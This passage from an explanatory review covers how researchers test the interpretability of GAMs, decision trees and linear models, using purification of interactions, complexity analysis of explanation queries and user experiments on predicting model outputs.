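*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proposes choosing between them by allowing a pairwise term to contain only what no single-input curve can express. Under the functional ANOVA, an older method for splitting a function into such parts, this means that every row and every column of the pairwise table must average zero, with each cell weighted by how common it is in the data.

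Their algorithm, which they call purification, moves the averages until the condition holds. For the product, the pairwise table starts with a 1 where both inputs are 1 and zeros elsewhere:

1. The row for x₁ = 1 contains 0 and 1 and averages 1/2. The algorithm subtracts 1/2 from both cells and adds it to the curve for x₁ at the value 1. The row for x₁ = 0 already averages zero.
2. The column for x₂ = 0 now contains 0 and −1/2, and the column for x₂ = 1 contains 0 and 1/2. Their averages, −1/4 and 1/4, go to the curve for x₂.
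3. The curve for x₁ has the values 0 and 1/2, which average 1/4. That amount goes to the constant.

The remainder is the right-hand side of the equation. One pass is enough when all cells are equally common. Otherwise, the algorithm repeats the passes, and Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges quickly.

The result depends on the weights. Suppose the two inputs are independent, and x₂ equals 1 for a share p of the population. After purification, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 has an effect of p. The effect would be 0.9 at a hospital where nine in ten patients have x₂ = 1, and 0.1 at one where one in ten do, even though the model and its predictions are the same. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret the effects without specifying a distribution of the data. The right choice is the true distribution, which is rarely known.

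These differences also appear in real models. In a model of California house prices, the heat map of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean until purification moved the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco into the single-input curves. Lengerich and colleagues also trained boosted trees to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score of reoffending risk that guides bail decisions. Purification changed the sign of many single-input effects. It had less effect on models trained like the pneumonia model, with the curves fitted before the pairs.

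The graphs can also mislead when a model predicts more than two outcomes. Suppose a model gives each patient a score for going home, staying on a ward or needing intensive care, and converts the scores to probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing each by their total. If someone adds the same curve for age to all three scores, every exponential grows by the same factor, which cancels in the division. All three graphs could then rise steeply with age even though the probabilities are unchanged. Zhang and colleagues, in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2019), proposed two axioms to exclude such graphs. Roughly, the curve for an outcome should rise where the model's average probability for that outcome rises, and it should have no unnecessary jumps.

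Purification allows a pass-or-fail test that needs no human participants. The tester specifies the distribution of the inputs and checks that every row and column of each interaction table averages zero under it. A model that passes has one definite set of graphs for that distribution, although the graphs may still be wrong about the world.

### Correlated inputs

Purification gives a unique answer only if the inputs can vary separately. If a dataset records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, any part of one curve can move to the other without changing the predictions. Additive models have this problem, called concurvity, when a sum of functions of the other inputs can exactly or nearly reproduce one input's curve.

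One way to measure concurvity is to compute the curve's value for every patient in the data, then find the sum of functions of the other inputs that comes closest to those values. The measure is the share of the values' variance that this sum reproduces. It ranges from 0, when the other inputs cannot replace this one at all, to 1, when they can replace it completely.

For example, suppose two yes-or-no inputs are each "yes" for half the patients and agree for 90% of patients. Their correlation is 0.8, so the share is 0.8² = 0.64. If the first input adds 1 to the score, a trainer could remove it and let the second add 0.8 instead. After centring, the score would change by 0.1 for the patients whose inputs agree and by 0.9 for the other 10%. Only that 10% provides clear evidence of which input matters. In a linear model, a share of 0.64 makes the variance of the estimated coefficient 1/(1 −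 0.64) ≈ 2.8 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated inputs.

In the readmission model, the top four terms for one high-risk patient were the number of inpatient visits ever, in the last twelve months, in the last six and in the last three. They contributed 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21. Each count includes the next, so they are bound to overlap heavily. Their total may be well established even if its division among the four graphs is partly an accident of training. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing inputs and retraining would change the graphs of the correlated inputs that remain.

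The measure is a scale with no built-in cut-off. A reader can use it to spot an unreliable curve, but not to identify the correct one.

### Equally accurate models with contradictory curves

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) tested how far curves can differ in practice. They trained GAMs with nine algorithms, including logistic regression, on ten datasets from medicine, criminal justice, finance and retail. Four of the algorithms had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866.

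On data about 6,172 defendants in Florida, the curves of similarly accurate models contradicted one another:

| Algorithm | AUC | Effect of race | Effect of length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy EBM, which always picks the most useful input next | 0.745 | Almost none | Not singled out |
| Splines, which produce smooth curves | 0.743 | Strong | Risk grows strongly |
| FLAM, which penalises every change in a curve | 0.742 | Present | None |

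The AUCs varied by about 0.015 between repeated runs, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of the three models. All three belong to the near-optimal set, the models of a class whose error is within a small margin of the best. A reader who saw only the greedy EBM would conclude that race plays no part in the data.

Chang and colleagues think the greedy model captures the influence of race through other inputs that are correlated with it. An ordinary EBM, which takes the inputs in turn, showed an effect of race. The two models had nearly the same overall error, but the greedy model's error was 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. There were only 31 Asian defendants, and the greedy model did better for the 11 Native American defendants. Census data on incomes give somewhat firmer evidence, because the smallest racial group had 271 people. The greedy model's error was 19% higher for that group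 and 5% higher overall.

This is a problem for tests that count inputs. A model that leaves out race as an input scores better on sparsity, but it may hide the pattern an auditor is looking for.

Some differences show what an algorithm can't represent. In data from intensive care, someone had filled in missing values of a lung measurement with the average, 332. Doctors tend to skip this measurement for healthier patients, so predicted risk should drop sharply at 332. The EBM and FLAM captured the drop, while the splines spread it from 300 to 600. The EBM's curve for blood pressure also dipped near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively just above certain thresholds.

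A second experiment weakens that reading. Chang and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with a GAM's predictions, so that they knew the true curves, and trained every algorithm on this data. Even when the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, the tree-based algorithms produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. A dip in an EBM's curve is therefore a reason to investigate, but on its own it is weak evidence of a threshold. The same is true of the jumps in the pneumonia model's age curve.

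Each algorithm received a score for how well it recovered these known curves in its worst case, from 0 for the worst algorithm to 100 for the best. The average scores were 54 for FLAM, 52 for XGBoost (another method based on trees), 38 for the EBM and 35 for splines. No algorithm scored consistently near 100.

Chang and colleagues recommend the tree-based methods after ranking models on six properties and adding up the ranks. The EBM came first with the lowest total, 12.5, followed by XGBoost with 13 and FLAM with 17. Models rank better on one of the six properties if they use more inputs. Without that property, the totals are 9 for XGBoost, 11.5 for the EBM and 12 for FLAM, so the order of the two tree-based methods depends on whether sparsity counts as a fault.

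### A list of constraints for insurance pricing

In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, the actuaries Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) take the opposite view of sparsity, making it one of six requirements for a pricing model. They propose that experts in each industry draw up a list of constraints, and that a model count as interpretable only if it meets them all. This would replace an open-ended argument about interpretability with a yes-or-no test.

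They apply the list to a neural additive model with pairwise terms:

| Requirement | How the model meets it | What settles whether it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact description of each input's effect | One network per input, drawn as a curve | The form of the model |
| Clear description of interactions | One network per pair, drawn as a heat map | The form of the model |
| Ranking of inputs by importance | The variance of each curve | Nothing, since a ranking always exists |
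| Sparsity | The modeller keeps the highest-ranked terms | The modeller's judgement |
| Monotonicity, for example a higher premium for a worse claims record | Constraints on the values of the curve | Inequalities that anyone can check |
| Smoothness | A penalty on bends during training | No stated threshold |

The proposal works best for monotonicity. Once experts have named the inputs that should only ever raise the premium, two testers will agree on whether a model complies. Sparsity and smoothness have no cut-off, so their tests are not really binary. On data from 163,212 Belgian motor policies, Laub and colleagues kept seven inputs and five pairs of inputs. They leave the choice of how many to keep to qualitative judgement, because the right number depends on the context and the user.

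The list is also somewhat circular. Laub and colleagues derived it partly from the features of GLMs and GAMs, which actuaries already consider interpretable, so an additive model was likely to pass. They did not test whether regulators or customers understand the result. On the Belgian data, their model was the most accurate of seven, but only slightly. Its error on the main measure was 0.3788, against 0.3795 for an ordinary neural network and 0.3803 for a GLM.

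The list omits uniqueness of the curves, which Laub and colleagues regard as "not directly related to interpretability". They do add a penalty to keep curves and pairwise terms separate, but it is weaker than the condition that Lengerich and colleagues impose. It requires only that a curve and its pairwise term be uncorrelated over the data, and it tolerates small deviations. If the curve for a driver's age is a straight line and ages are spread evenly around their average, a U-shaped effect of age could appear in a heat map without incurring any penalty. A reader of the curve would then miss that both the youngest and the oldest drivers have more accidents.

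### Several curves for one input

Pairwise terms improve accuracy but spread an input's effect over several graphs. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) extends additive models differently, by giving each input several curves and using simple conditions on the other inputs to determine which one applies. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the working-day curve adds 246 rentals and the day-off curve subtracts 122.

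Across 24 datasets, these models were more accurate than an EBM without pairs on 11 and never less accurate. Compared with an EBM with pairs, they were more accurate on one dataset, less accurate on 11 and tied on 12. On average, they needed about eight more curves than a GAM.

In the new form, an input's own curves can leave out part of its effect. In the rental model, the curves for temperature and year both depend on the hour, and both switch between 6 and 7 am. Changing the hour from 6 to 7 therefore also changes what these two inputs contribute, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals that the hour's curves don't include. A dotted line with an arrow marks the place and shows the direction of the extra change, but not its exact size.

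The curves are not unique either. Suppose two thirds of the data come from working days. Someone could raise the hour's working-day curve by 50 and lower its day-off curve by 100, then make the opposite changes to the separate term for the type of day. Every prediction would stay the same, and every term would still average zero, but the hour's curve at 8 am would change from +246 to +296 on working days and from −122 to −222 on days off. The paper leaves uniqueness to future work.

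### Whether people read the plots correctly

None of the tests so far involves a reader. Kruschel and colleagues, whose low ranking of decision trees Billa and colleagues disputed, assessed visual properties of the plots. These properties may affect how easily someone reads a curve, but they don't show whether it is informative. For example, the greedy EBM's nearly flat line for race is very easy to read but uninformative.

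People who have experience with models can still misread their plots. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists who used plots from GAMs and from a post-hoc method. Participants trusted the plots too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

The 2026 work on locally additive models included an online experiment with 25 people, from novices to experts in machine learning. They answered questions about how predicted bicycle rentals change with the hour, once using a plot with several curves and once using a single curve with heat maps. They got 54% right with the plot of several curves and 34% with the single curve and heat maps. Among the 13 who described themselves as advanced or expert, the figures were 65% and 31%.

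The experimenters did not vary the order of the two conditions or the dataset used in each, so practice or an easier dataset could account for part of the gap in scores. These factors less easily explain why scores were low even in the better condition. The questions concerned one input in a model of an everyday subject, yet people answered nearly half of them wrongly with the better plots.

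## Decision trees: size and computational difficulty as tests

Two tests of decision trees don't require human readers. One counts the parts of the tree, and the other measures how hard it is for a computer to answer precise questions about the tree's predictions.

### One path or the whole tree

In a decision tree of depth ten, each prediction starts at the root and passes through at most ten questions to reach a leaf, which holds the answer. The number of possible leaves doubles with each level, so a full tree of this depth has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves and 1,023 questions. At ten seconds per question, a person could trace one prediction in under two minutes but would need almost three hours to read every question.

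Lipton left open which of these matters for simulatability, and the answer depends on the reader. An applicant who wants to know why a lender refused her needs to read only one path, while an auditor who wants to know whether the tree ever penalises a postcode needs to read them all. The auditor can't judge from depth alone how much there is to read. A chain of ten questions, in which one answer to each leads straight to a leaf, also has depth ten but only 11 leaves.

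### Why counts do not compare across classes

According to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), researchers often use size as a measure of interpretability, for example the number of rules, the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* sets out such measures class by class:

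| Class of model | For one prediction | For the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and additive models | Coefficients that influence the prediction | Number and magnitude of coefficients, plus any curves and interactions |
| Rules | Conditions in the rule that applies | Number of rules and their length |
| Trees | Questions on one path | Depth, nodes and leaves |
| Nearest neighbours | Similar cases retrieved | Cases stored and the cost of comparing them |

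The printed formula for linear models contains an error. It subtracts the number of non-zero weights from the number of inputs, so a model with five non-zero weights among 400 would score 395, but according to the text, complexity grows with the number of non-zero weights. The alternative, adding up the magnitudes of the weights, depends on the units of the inputs.

A count of five involves different work in each row. Using five weights requires arithmetic, while checking five conditions requires only comparisons. Five neighbours with 20 inputs each have 100 values to look at, and someone must first find those neighbours among all the stored cases.

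Even rule-based models are hard to compare with each other using the table's measure. In a rule list, the first rule that applies decides the answer. If that is the tenth rule and every rule has two conditions, the measure for one prediction is two, but the reader must also confirm that the nine earlier rules don't apply. In an unordered set, several rules can apply at once and a vote settles the answer, so the reader has to find all of them.

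The same function can also be much larger in one form than in another. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady job and low debt, or a guarantor and collateral. Two rules with two conditions each describe this policy, but the smallest tree for it has six questions and seven leaves, and no linear model can reproduce it. A function that outputs "yes" when at least six of its eleven inputs are "yes" needs only eleven equal weights as a linear model, but 924 leaves as a tree, because no path can end before six of its answers are the same.

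Sparsity, meaning the use of few inputs, is easier to compare. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as a popular and often suitable proxy for complexity. But a model with few inputs can still be large, since a tree can contain a hundred questions about age alone.

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl proposed measures in 2019 that apply to any class of model. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) describes them as the number of inputs, the strength of the interactions and the complexity of the main effects (what each input does apart from its interactions). These measures depend on the model's predictions rather than its form, so the model with eleven weights and the tree with 924 leaves would get the same scores.

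That makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out what a reader of the model has to follow. A neural network that made the same predictions would get the same scores. The measures therefore show how easily someone could summarise the predictions in a post-hoc explanation. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) counts inputs, interactions and effects that both rise and fall, and warns that a model with low counts can still be complex and need not be intrinsically interpretable. It uses these counts because low ones make the predictions easy to summarise. For example, if a model has a few inputs that don't interact and whose effects only rise, raising any of them raises the prediction.

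### Where depth limits come from

Authors who want a readable tree often stop at a depth of three to five. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* uses a depth of three in its Covid-19 example and says this makes the tree more interpretable, but it offers no evidence for choosing that depth. Authors probably choose these depths partly for convenience, because a tree of depth three has at most eight leaves and one of depth five has at most 32, and either fits on a page.

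The other common argument is based on the limits of human cognition. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) cites those limits as a reason to keep explanations short. They could justify short paths, but a reader with the tree on paper does not have to memorise anything, and the argument provides no basis for distinguishing a depth of five from a depth of six.

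Izza and colleagues limited trees to a depth of six in their experiments because deeper trees usually had a larger share of paths with unnecessary conditions, and shallower trees were no more accurate. These reasons justify the limit better than convention would, but they concern the data and the explanations rather than what a reader can understand.

Their results also show that a tree's depth only loosely controls its size. With the same tree-learning software, a tree of depth six had 25 nodes on German credit data and 127 on data about printed letters. Limiting depth also reduces accuracy more on some datasets than on others. At depth six, the software classified 100% of mushrooms correctly but only 58% of letters.

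### Questions with exact answers

The second kind of test starts from explainability queries, which are precisely stated questions about a model's output. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) illustrates three of them with an imaginary journal that uses software to accept or reject papers. An editor could tell a rejected author that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough to get the paper accepted. She could say that the paper would have been rejected whatever its content, because it had more than ten pages in a font smaller than 11 points. Or she could say that the journal accepts only one in 20 papers that don't cite it.

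For a model with yes-or-no inputs, the three queries are:

- Smallest change: what is the smallest number of inputs that someone would have to change to flip the output?
- Smallest sufficient set: what is the smallest set of inputs whose present values guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are?
- Counting: if some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to a "yes"?

An applicant to the lender above has a steady job, high debt, a guarantor and collateral, and she gets the loan. Losing the guarantor would flip the decision, so the smallest change that flips it is one input. Her guarantor and collateral together are a smallest sufficient set. If only the guarantor is fixed, five of the eight combinations of the other three inputs lead to approval.

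### Conditions that make no difference

People usually treat the path through a tree as the explanation of its prediction. Every path is sufficient, but it may contain more than it needs. The lender's policy has the same form as an example from Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, and its tree has these seven paths, where a dash means that the path skips the question:

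| Job | Debt | Guarantor | Collateral | Answer | Conditions that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | – | – | Approve | Job, debt |
| Yes | High | Yes | Yes | Approve | Guarantor, collateral |
| Yes | High | Yes | No | Refuse | Debt, collateral |
| Yes | High | No | – | Refuse | Debt, guarantor |
| No | – | Yes | Yes | Approve | Guarantor, collateral |
| No | – | Yes | No | Refuse | Job, collateral |
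| No | – | No | – | Refuse | Job, guarantor |

Two conditions are always enough, but five of the seven paths contain three or four. The applicant's path is the second one. Someone who read her path as the reason for her approval might conclude that high debt had counted in her favour.

Removing a question would not help, because the tree would then make mistakes. Izza and colleagues extend the example to any even number of inputs, where one path contains every input although two are enough.

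Their 2022 paper proves a stronger result with an even simpler function, which outputs "yes" if at least one of m inputs is "yes". Whichever input the tree tests first, a "yes" ends the path and a "no" leaves the same problem with one fewer input. The longest path to a "yes" output therefore has m − 1 "no" answers followed by one "yes", although that last answer alone is enough to determine the output. This holds for every accurate tree, whatever algorithm built it.

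Redundant conditions are common in practice too. In a textbook example about whether to play tennis, one path tests for high humidity and an overcast outlook, although an overcast outlook alone determines the prediction. In a tree for loan data, 73% of the 23 paths had redundant conditions, as did 86% of the 22 paths in a tree for car data. Trees for handwritten digits had none. In published trees from algorithms that search for the best sparse tree, Izza and colleagues found redundant conditions in 55% to 75% of paths. One of these paths had five conditions but needed only two.

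A computer can remove surplus conditions quickly. It drops one condition at a time and checks whether any path with a different answer has become possible. If so, it restores the condition. For the approved applicant, it can drop the job and then the debt, because every path to a refusal still conflicts with her guarantor or her collateral. If it then drops the guarantor, the last path in the table becomes possible, so it has to keep the guarantor. It also has to keep the collateral.

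This procedure finds a set that can't be reduced any further, but not necessarily the smallest set. Suppose another lender approves anyone who has collateral, and anyone who has both a job and a guarantor. If an applicant has all three and the computer drops the collateral first, the job and the guarantor remain. It can't drop either of them, although the collateral alone would have been enough.

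Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having succinct explanations. Redundancy does not make a tree less simulatable, though, because a person can still follow a redundant path by hand. It does mean that a tree's depth can overstate how long an explanation has to be. In the lender's tree, the longest path has four conditions, but no prediction needs more than two to explain it.

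The guarantee behind a sufficient set covers every combination of inputs, including impossible ones such as a retired ten-year-old, so the set may include conditions that aren't needed for any real case. Izza and colleagues offer a version of their method that can exclude impossible combinations if someone writes them down as rules.

### Trees, linear models and neural networks

A query's computational difficulty depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the model. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, an algorithm whose steps equal the square of the number of inputs takes 10,000 steps. Trying every combination of those inputs takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

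NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, which researchers believe is harder than deciding whether a solution exists.

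Barceló and colleagues use these classes to compare models. They call one class of models more interpretable than another for a given query if the query falls into a lower complexity class. Their models have yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and they add a fourth query, which checks whether a proposed set of inputs is sufficient:

| Query | Trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
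| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Polynomial | Harder than NP |
| Checking a sufficient set | Polynomial | Polynomial | As hard as NP |
| Counting | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Harder than NP" means that even a computer that could solve any NP problem in a single step probably couldn't solve the problem efficiently. Checking a sufficient set in a network belongs to coNP, the counterpart of NP in which a computer can quickly verify a counterexample.

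Finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs is computationally harder for decision trees than for linear models. For every path to the opposite answer, the set must contain at least one input that conflicts with that path. Choosing the fewest inputs is hard because one input can block many paths, and different inputs can block some of the same ones.

In a linear model, each input's contribution doesn't depend on the other inputs, so a computer can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the current output. Suppose a model whose inputs are 0 or 1 outputs yes when 5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ is at least 4, and all three inputs are 1. The sum is 10. Keeping only x₁ fixed guarantees a sum of at least 5, so x₁ alone is sufficient for a yes. The same ranking gives the fewest inputs that must change to reverse the output. Setting x₁ to 0 leaves 5, which is still a yes, but setting x₂ to 0 as well leaves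 2, so two inputs must change.

Counting the combinations that get a "yes" reverses the order, because it is easier for a tree than for a linear model. The leaves of a tree don't overlap, so a computer can work out how many combinations each "yes" leaf covers and add them up. The lender's three approving paths cover 4, 1 and 2 of the 16 possible applicants, a total of 7. For a linear model, the computer would have to count how many combinations of weights reach the threshold, and no known shortcut works for all weights.

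Linear models still have an advantage over networks here. A computer can efficiently approximate the count for a linear model, or find it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers, as in a points-based credit score. Neither is true of networks in general.

The results fit the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, but they don't rank either trees or linear models above the other overall. The standard complexity classes also could not separate shallow networks from deep ones. To do that, Barceló and colleagues needed a finer theory, limits on the precision of the weights, and a further unproven assumption. They could then rank six-layer networks as more interpretable than 36-layer ones on the task of finding the smallest change.

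### Additive models and the storage of curves

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, asked the same kind of question about GAMs. They covered splines, neural networks and boosted trees as ways of producing the curves, and three kinds of input. Some inputs have only a few possible values, others have a long range of separate values, and others are continuous. For the smallest sufficient set in a GAM that gives a yes-or-no answer, they report:

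| Curves | Few possible values per input | General discrete or continuous inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Splines | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Neural networks | Polynomial | At least as hard as NP |
| Boosted trees | Polynomial | At least as hard as NP |

A computer can rank the inputs of a GAM much as it ranks those of a linear model, once it knows the highest and lowest value of each curve. If a curve is a spline, the computer can calculate these values directly, because a spline consists of simple polynomial pieces. If an input has only a few possible values, the computer can try them all, whatever produced the curve. Neither method works for a neural network with a continuous input, because even a network with a single input can produce a curve with an enormous number of bends.

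The entry for boosted trees depends on how the trees store their splits. If each split only compares the input with a threshold, the curve can change only at those thresholds. A computer could then find the curve's highest and lowest values by trying one point in each interval between thresholds, so the hardness result cannot apply to curves in that form.

The difficulty of finding the smallest change follows the same pattern as the table, but counting is #P-complete for every kind of curve. So the additive form makes some queries easier but not others. Even with continuous inputs, finding the smallest sufficient set is easier for a neural additive model than for an ordinary network, but checking a proposed set is equally hard for both.

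Another query is whether an input ever affects the output. Suppose three yes-or-no inputs add 3, 3 and 1 points, and the model approves anyone with at least 5.5. Without the third input, the possible totals are 0, 3 and 6. Adding a point makes them 1, 4 and 7, which moves none of them across the threshold, so the third input never matters, although a count of non-zero weights would include it. The number of totals to check can double with each additional input, and Bassan and colleagues prove that the query is hard even when every input has few values. The query is easy for splines with continuous inputs, because an input is redundant only if its curve is zero everywhere.

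They suggest two remedies for hard cases. A modeller can divide each input into bins, as many GAM programs already do, so that the computer has few values to try. The modeller can also store the coefficients with less precision, which makes counting feasible when inputs have few values. Either step can change the model's predictions, so a modeller would have to check how much accuracy is lost.

### Difficulty for a machine and for a person

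One objection to using computational complexity as a test is that it measures a machine's worst-case work rather than the difficulty a person faces. The theory describes how work grows across a class of models, including contrived ones, whereas a reader has only one model to understand. For a path with ten conditions, a computer can try all 1,024 subsets in an instant, even though the general problem is NP-hard. Conversely, it can quickly find the smallest change in a tree with a million leaves, even though nobody could read the tree.

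In the results for GAMs, a spline and a neural network that trace the same curve can fall into different complexity classes, even though a person sees the same graph and has the same trouble with it.

Barceló and colleagues accept much of this. They describe their work as comparing a formal notion of interpretability with folk wisdom, and do not claim to have found the right definition. They also acknowledge that the ranking depends on the choice of queries and that worst-case analysis may miss what makes a model hard to interpret in practice.

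One reply is that a person can't carry out a procedure faster than a computer. If no quick method exists for a query, then nobody can answer it both quickly and reliably for every large model. But a query that is easy for a computer may still take a person too long. The argument also carries little weight for small models, where trying every possibility is quick.

A better reply is that people need not answer the queries themselves. A lender could have software tell each refused applicant which facts were enough for the refusal. For a tree, the software can always produce a correct list from which no fact can be removed, and do so in polynomial time. For a large neural network, it may have to use an approximation that could be wrong. On this view, the complexity of a query tests whether exact post-hoc explanations are computationally feasible, and a model can pass that test without being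 transparent.

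## Asking people to predict what a model will do

A model is simulatable if people can predict its output, so the direct way to test this is to have them try. An experimenter shows participants a model and an input, asks what the model will output, and compares their answers with the real output. Node counts and complexity classes are only proxies for this measurement. However, these experiments also show that people can predict a model's output well and still use the model badly.

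### The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The smaller of two versions was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

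The larger version added six inputs, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The two versions were almost equally accurate, and their predictions agreed for nearly every apartment in the experiments when rounded to the nearest $100,000.

In the first experiment, the team randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups of about 250. Four groups each had a model with either two or eight inputs and its coefficients either shown or hidden, and the fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, so the four groups with a model differed only in how the experimenters presented it.

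After ten practice apartments, participants with a model went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. If m is the model's prediction, uₘ the guess at that prediction and uₐ the participant's own estimate of the price, the two main measures are

simulation error = |m − uₘ|

deviation from the model = |m − uₐ|

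For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the small model predicts $350,000 + $925,000 − $260,000 = $1,015,000, which the screen showed as $1.0 million. Someone who guessed $1.2 million had a simulation error of $200,000.

Showing people the formula helped them simulate the model only when the formula was short. People who saw two coefficients had a lower simulation error than the other groups (p < 0.001). People who saw eight had the highest error, higher than those who saw none, who could presumably still extrapolate from the practice apartments.

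Being better able to predict the model's output did not make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, the group that saw a model with two visible coefficients deviated from it about as much as the group whose model had eight hidden ones (p = 0.5). Following the model more closely would have helped both groups, because participants' own estimates were on average less accurate than the model's, though more accurate than those of people who had no model.

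The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. The first had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the small model priced it $541,000 above its actual price of $649,000. The second was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it at about $1.5 million. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction for the invented apartment than people who could not (p = 0.003), but the groups did not differ significantly for the first apartment.

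A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten to match typical American ones, gave the same pattern.

### Why better simulation did not bring better decisions

The task is part of the reason. Participants saw the model's prediction before they estimated the price, so being able to calculate that prediction gave them no new information. They needed to know when the prediction was wrong, which depended on the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Neither version of the model used that ratio.

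Simulating a model well can even make people's own estimates worse when the model is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect an anchoring effect, in which people's estimates stay close to a number they already have in view. Participants who knew the two coefficients could work out the inflated prediction, and their guess of that prediction was still on the screen when they estimated the price. Participants without coefficients apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guesses of its prediction were too low, but this gave them a more sensible starting point for estimating the price.

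The team's other explanation is information overload. People busy with coefficients may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before seeing a model. Visible coefficients then made no significant difference to how well people corrected the model's mistakes. Making an estimate first may have led them to notice the odd layouts. The experiment also measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's prediction, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means adopting the prediction. The group with two visible coefficients did not differ significantly on this measure from the group with eight hidden ones.

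In the fourth experiment, 800 people saw the model's predictions without first guessing what the model would predict, so no earlier guess could anchor them. Half saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated predictions than people who did not, so the effect does not require a prior guess. With the warning, the difference disappeared for one apartment (p = 0.996) and was inconclusive for the other (p = 0.10). This fits the overload explanation, although the experiment did not measure what people paid attention to.

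Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had themselves used the coefficients to find the model's weakness, a high value on each extra bathroom, and chose the unusual apartments accordingly. The same coefficients hindered laypeople pricing one apartment after another. A simulatable model may therefore suit an auditor better than the person who has to act on its predictions, though experts on apartments might have done better than these participants.

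### Trees, logistic regression and a small neural network

The apartment experiments varied how linear models were presented, while Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared classes of model in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people online and asked each to run a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The models used invented data with letters for input names, so nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject.

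Participants saw the decision tree as a diagram and the other two models as worksheets with a blank for every product and sum. On the worksheets, they could calculate the last step by typing it into Google's search bar. In the simulation task, they worked out whether the model's answer was yes or no. In the what-if task that followed, the experimenters changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. Participants could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it.

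The analysis covers 930 people who passed a check on simple addition and said that they had fully tried:

| Model | Simulation correct | What-if correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Slack and colleagues count a model as locally interpretable if people beat chance (50%) on both the simulation task and the what-if task. Decision trees and logistic regression met this standard, but the neural network passed only the simulation task.

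Beating chance is a low standard. If everyone who couldn't work out an answer guessed, the 64% correct for the logistic regression would mean that only 27% of people worked it out. The figure would be 54% for the tree and 20% for the network. With a pass mark of 90% correct, all three models would fail. Slack and colleagues describe their tasks as a lower bound, meaning that a model should not count as locally interpretable if people fail the tasks on it.

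The worksheet may also have made logistic regression look harder than it is. The model's output exceeds 0.5 exactly when the weighted sum is above zero, so participants could have answered from the sign of the sum. The instructions required them to calculate the probability too, which added a step where they could make a mistake.

The team also tested a proxy measure that applies to all three classes, the number of operations a computer performs to make one prediction. In a tree, each question takes three operations: fetching the input's value, checking whether the path has ended and making the comparison. Reaching the answer takes two more, so a path with five questions takes 17 operations and one with ten takes 32.

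People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some simulations of the network took more than half an hour. Accuracy clearly fell as the count rose for trees, but showed no clear trend within the other two classes. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations. But only the neural networks were that large, so the study cannot separate the effects of size and model type. The count also weights arithmetic and comparisons equally.

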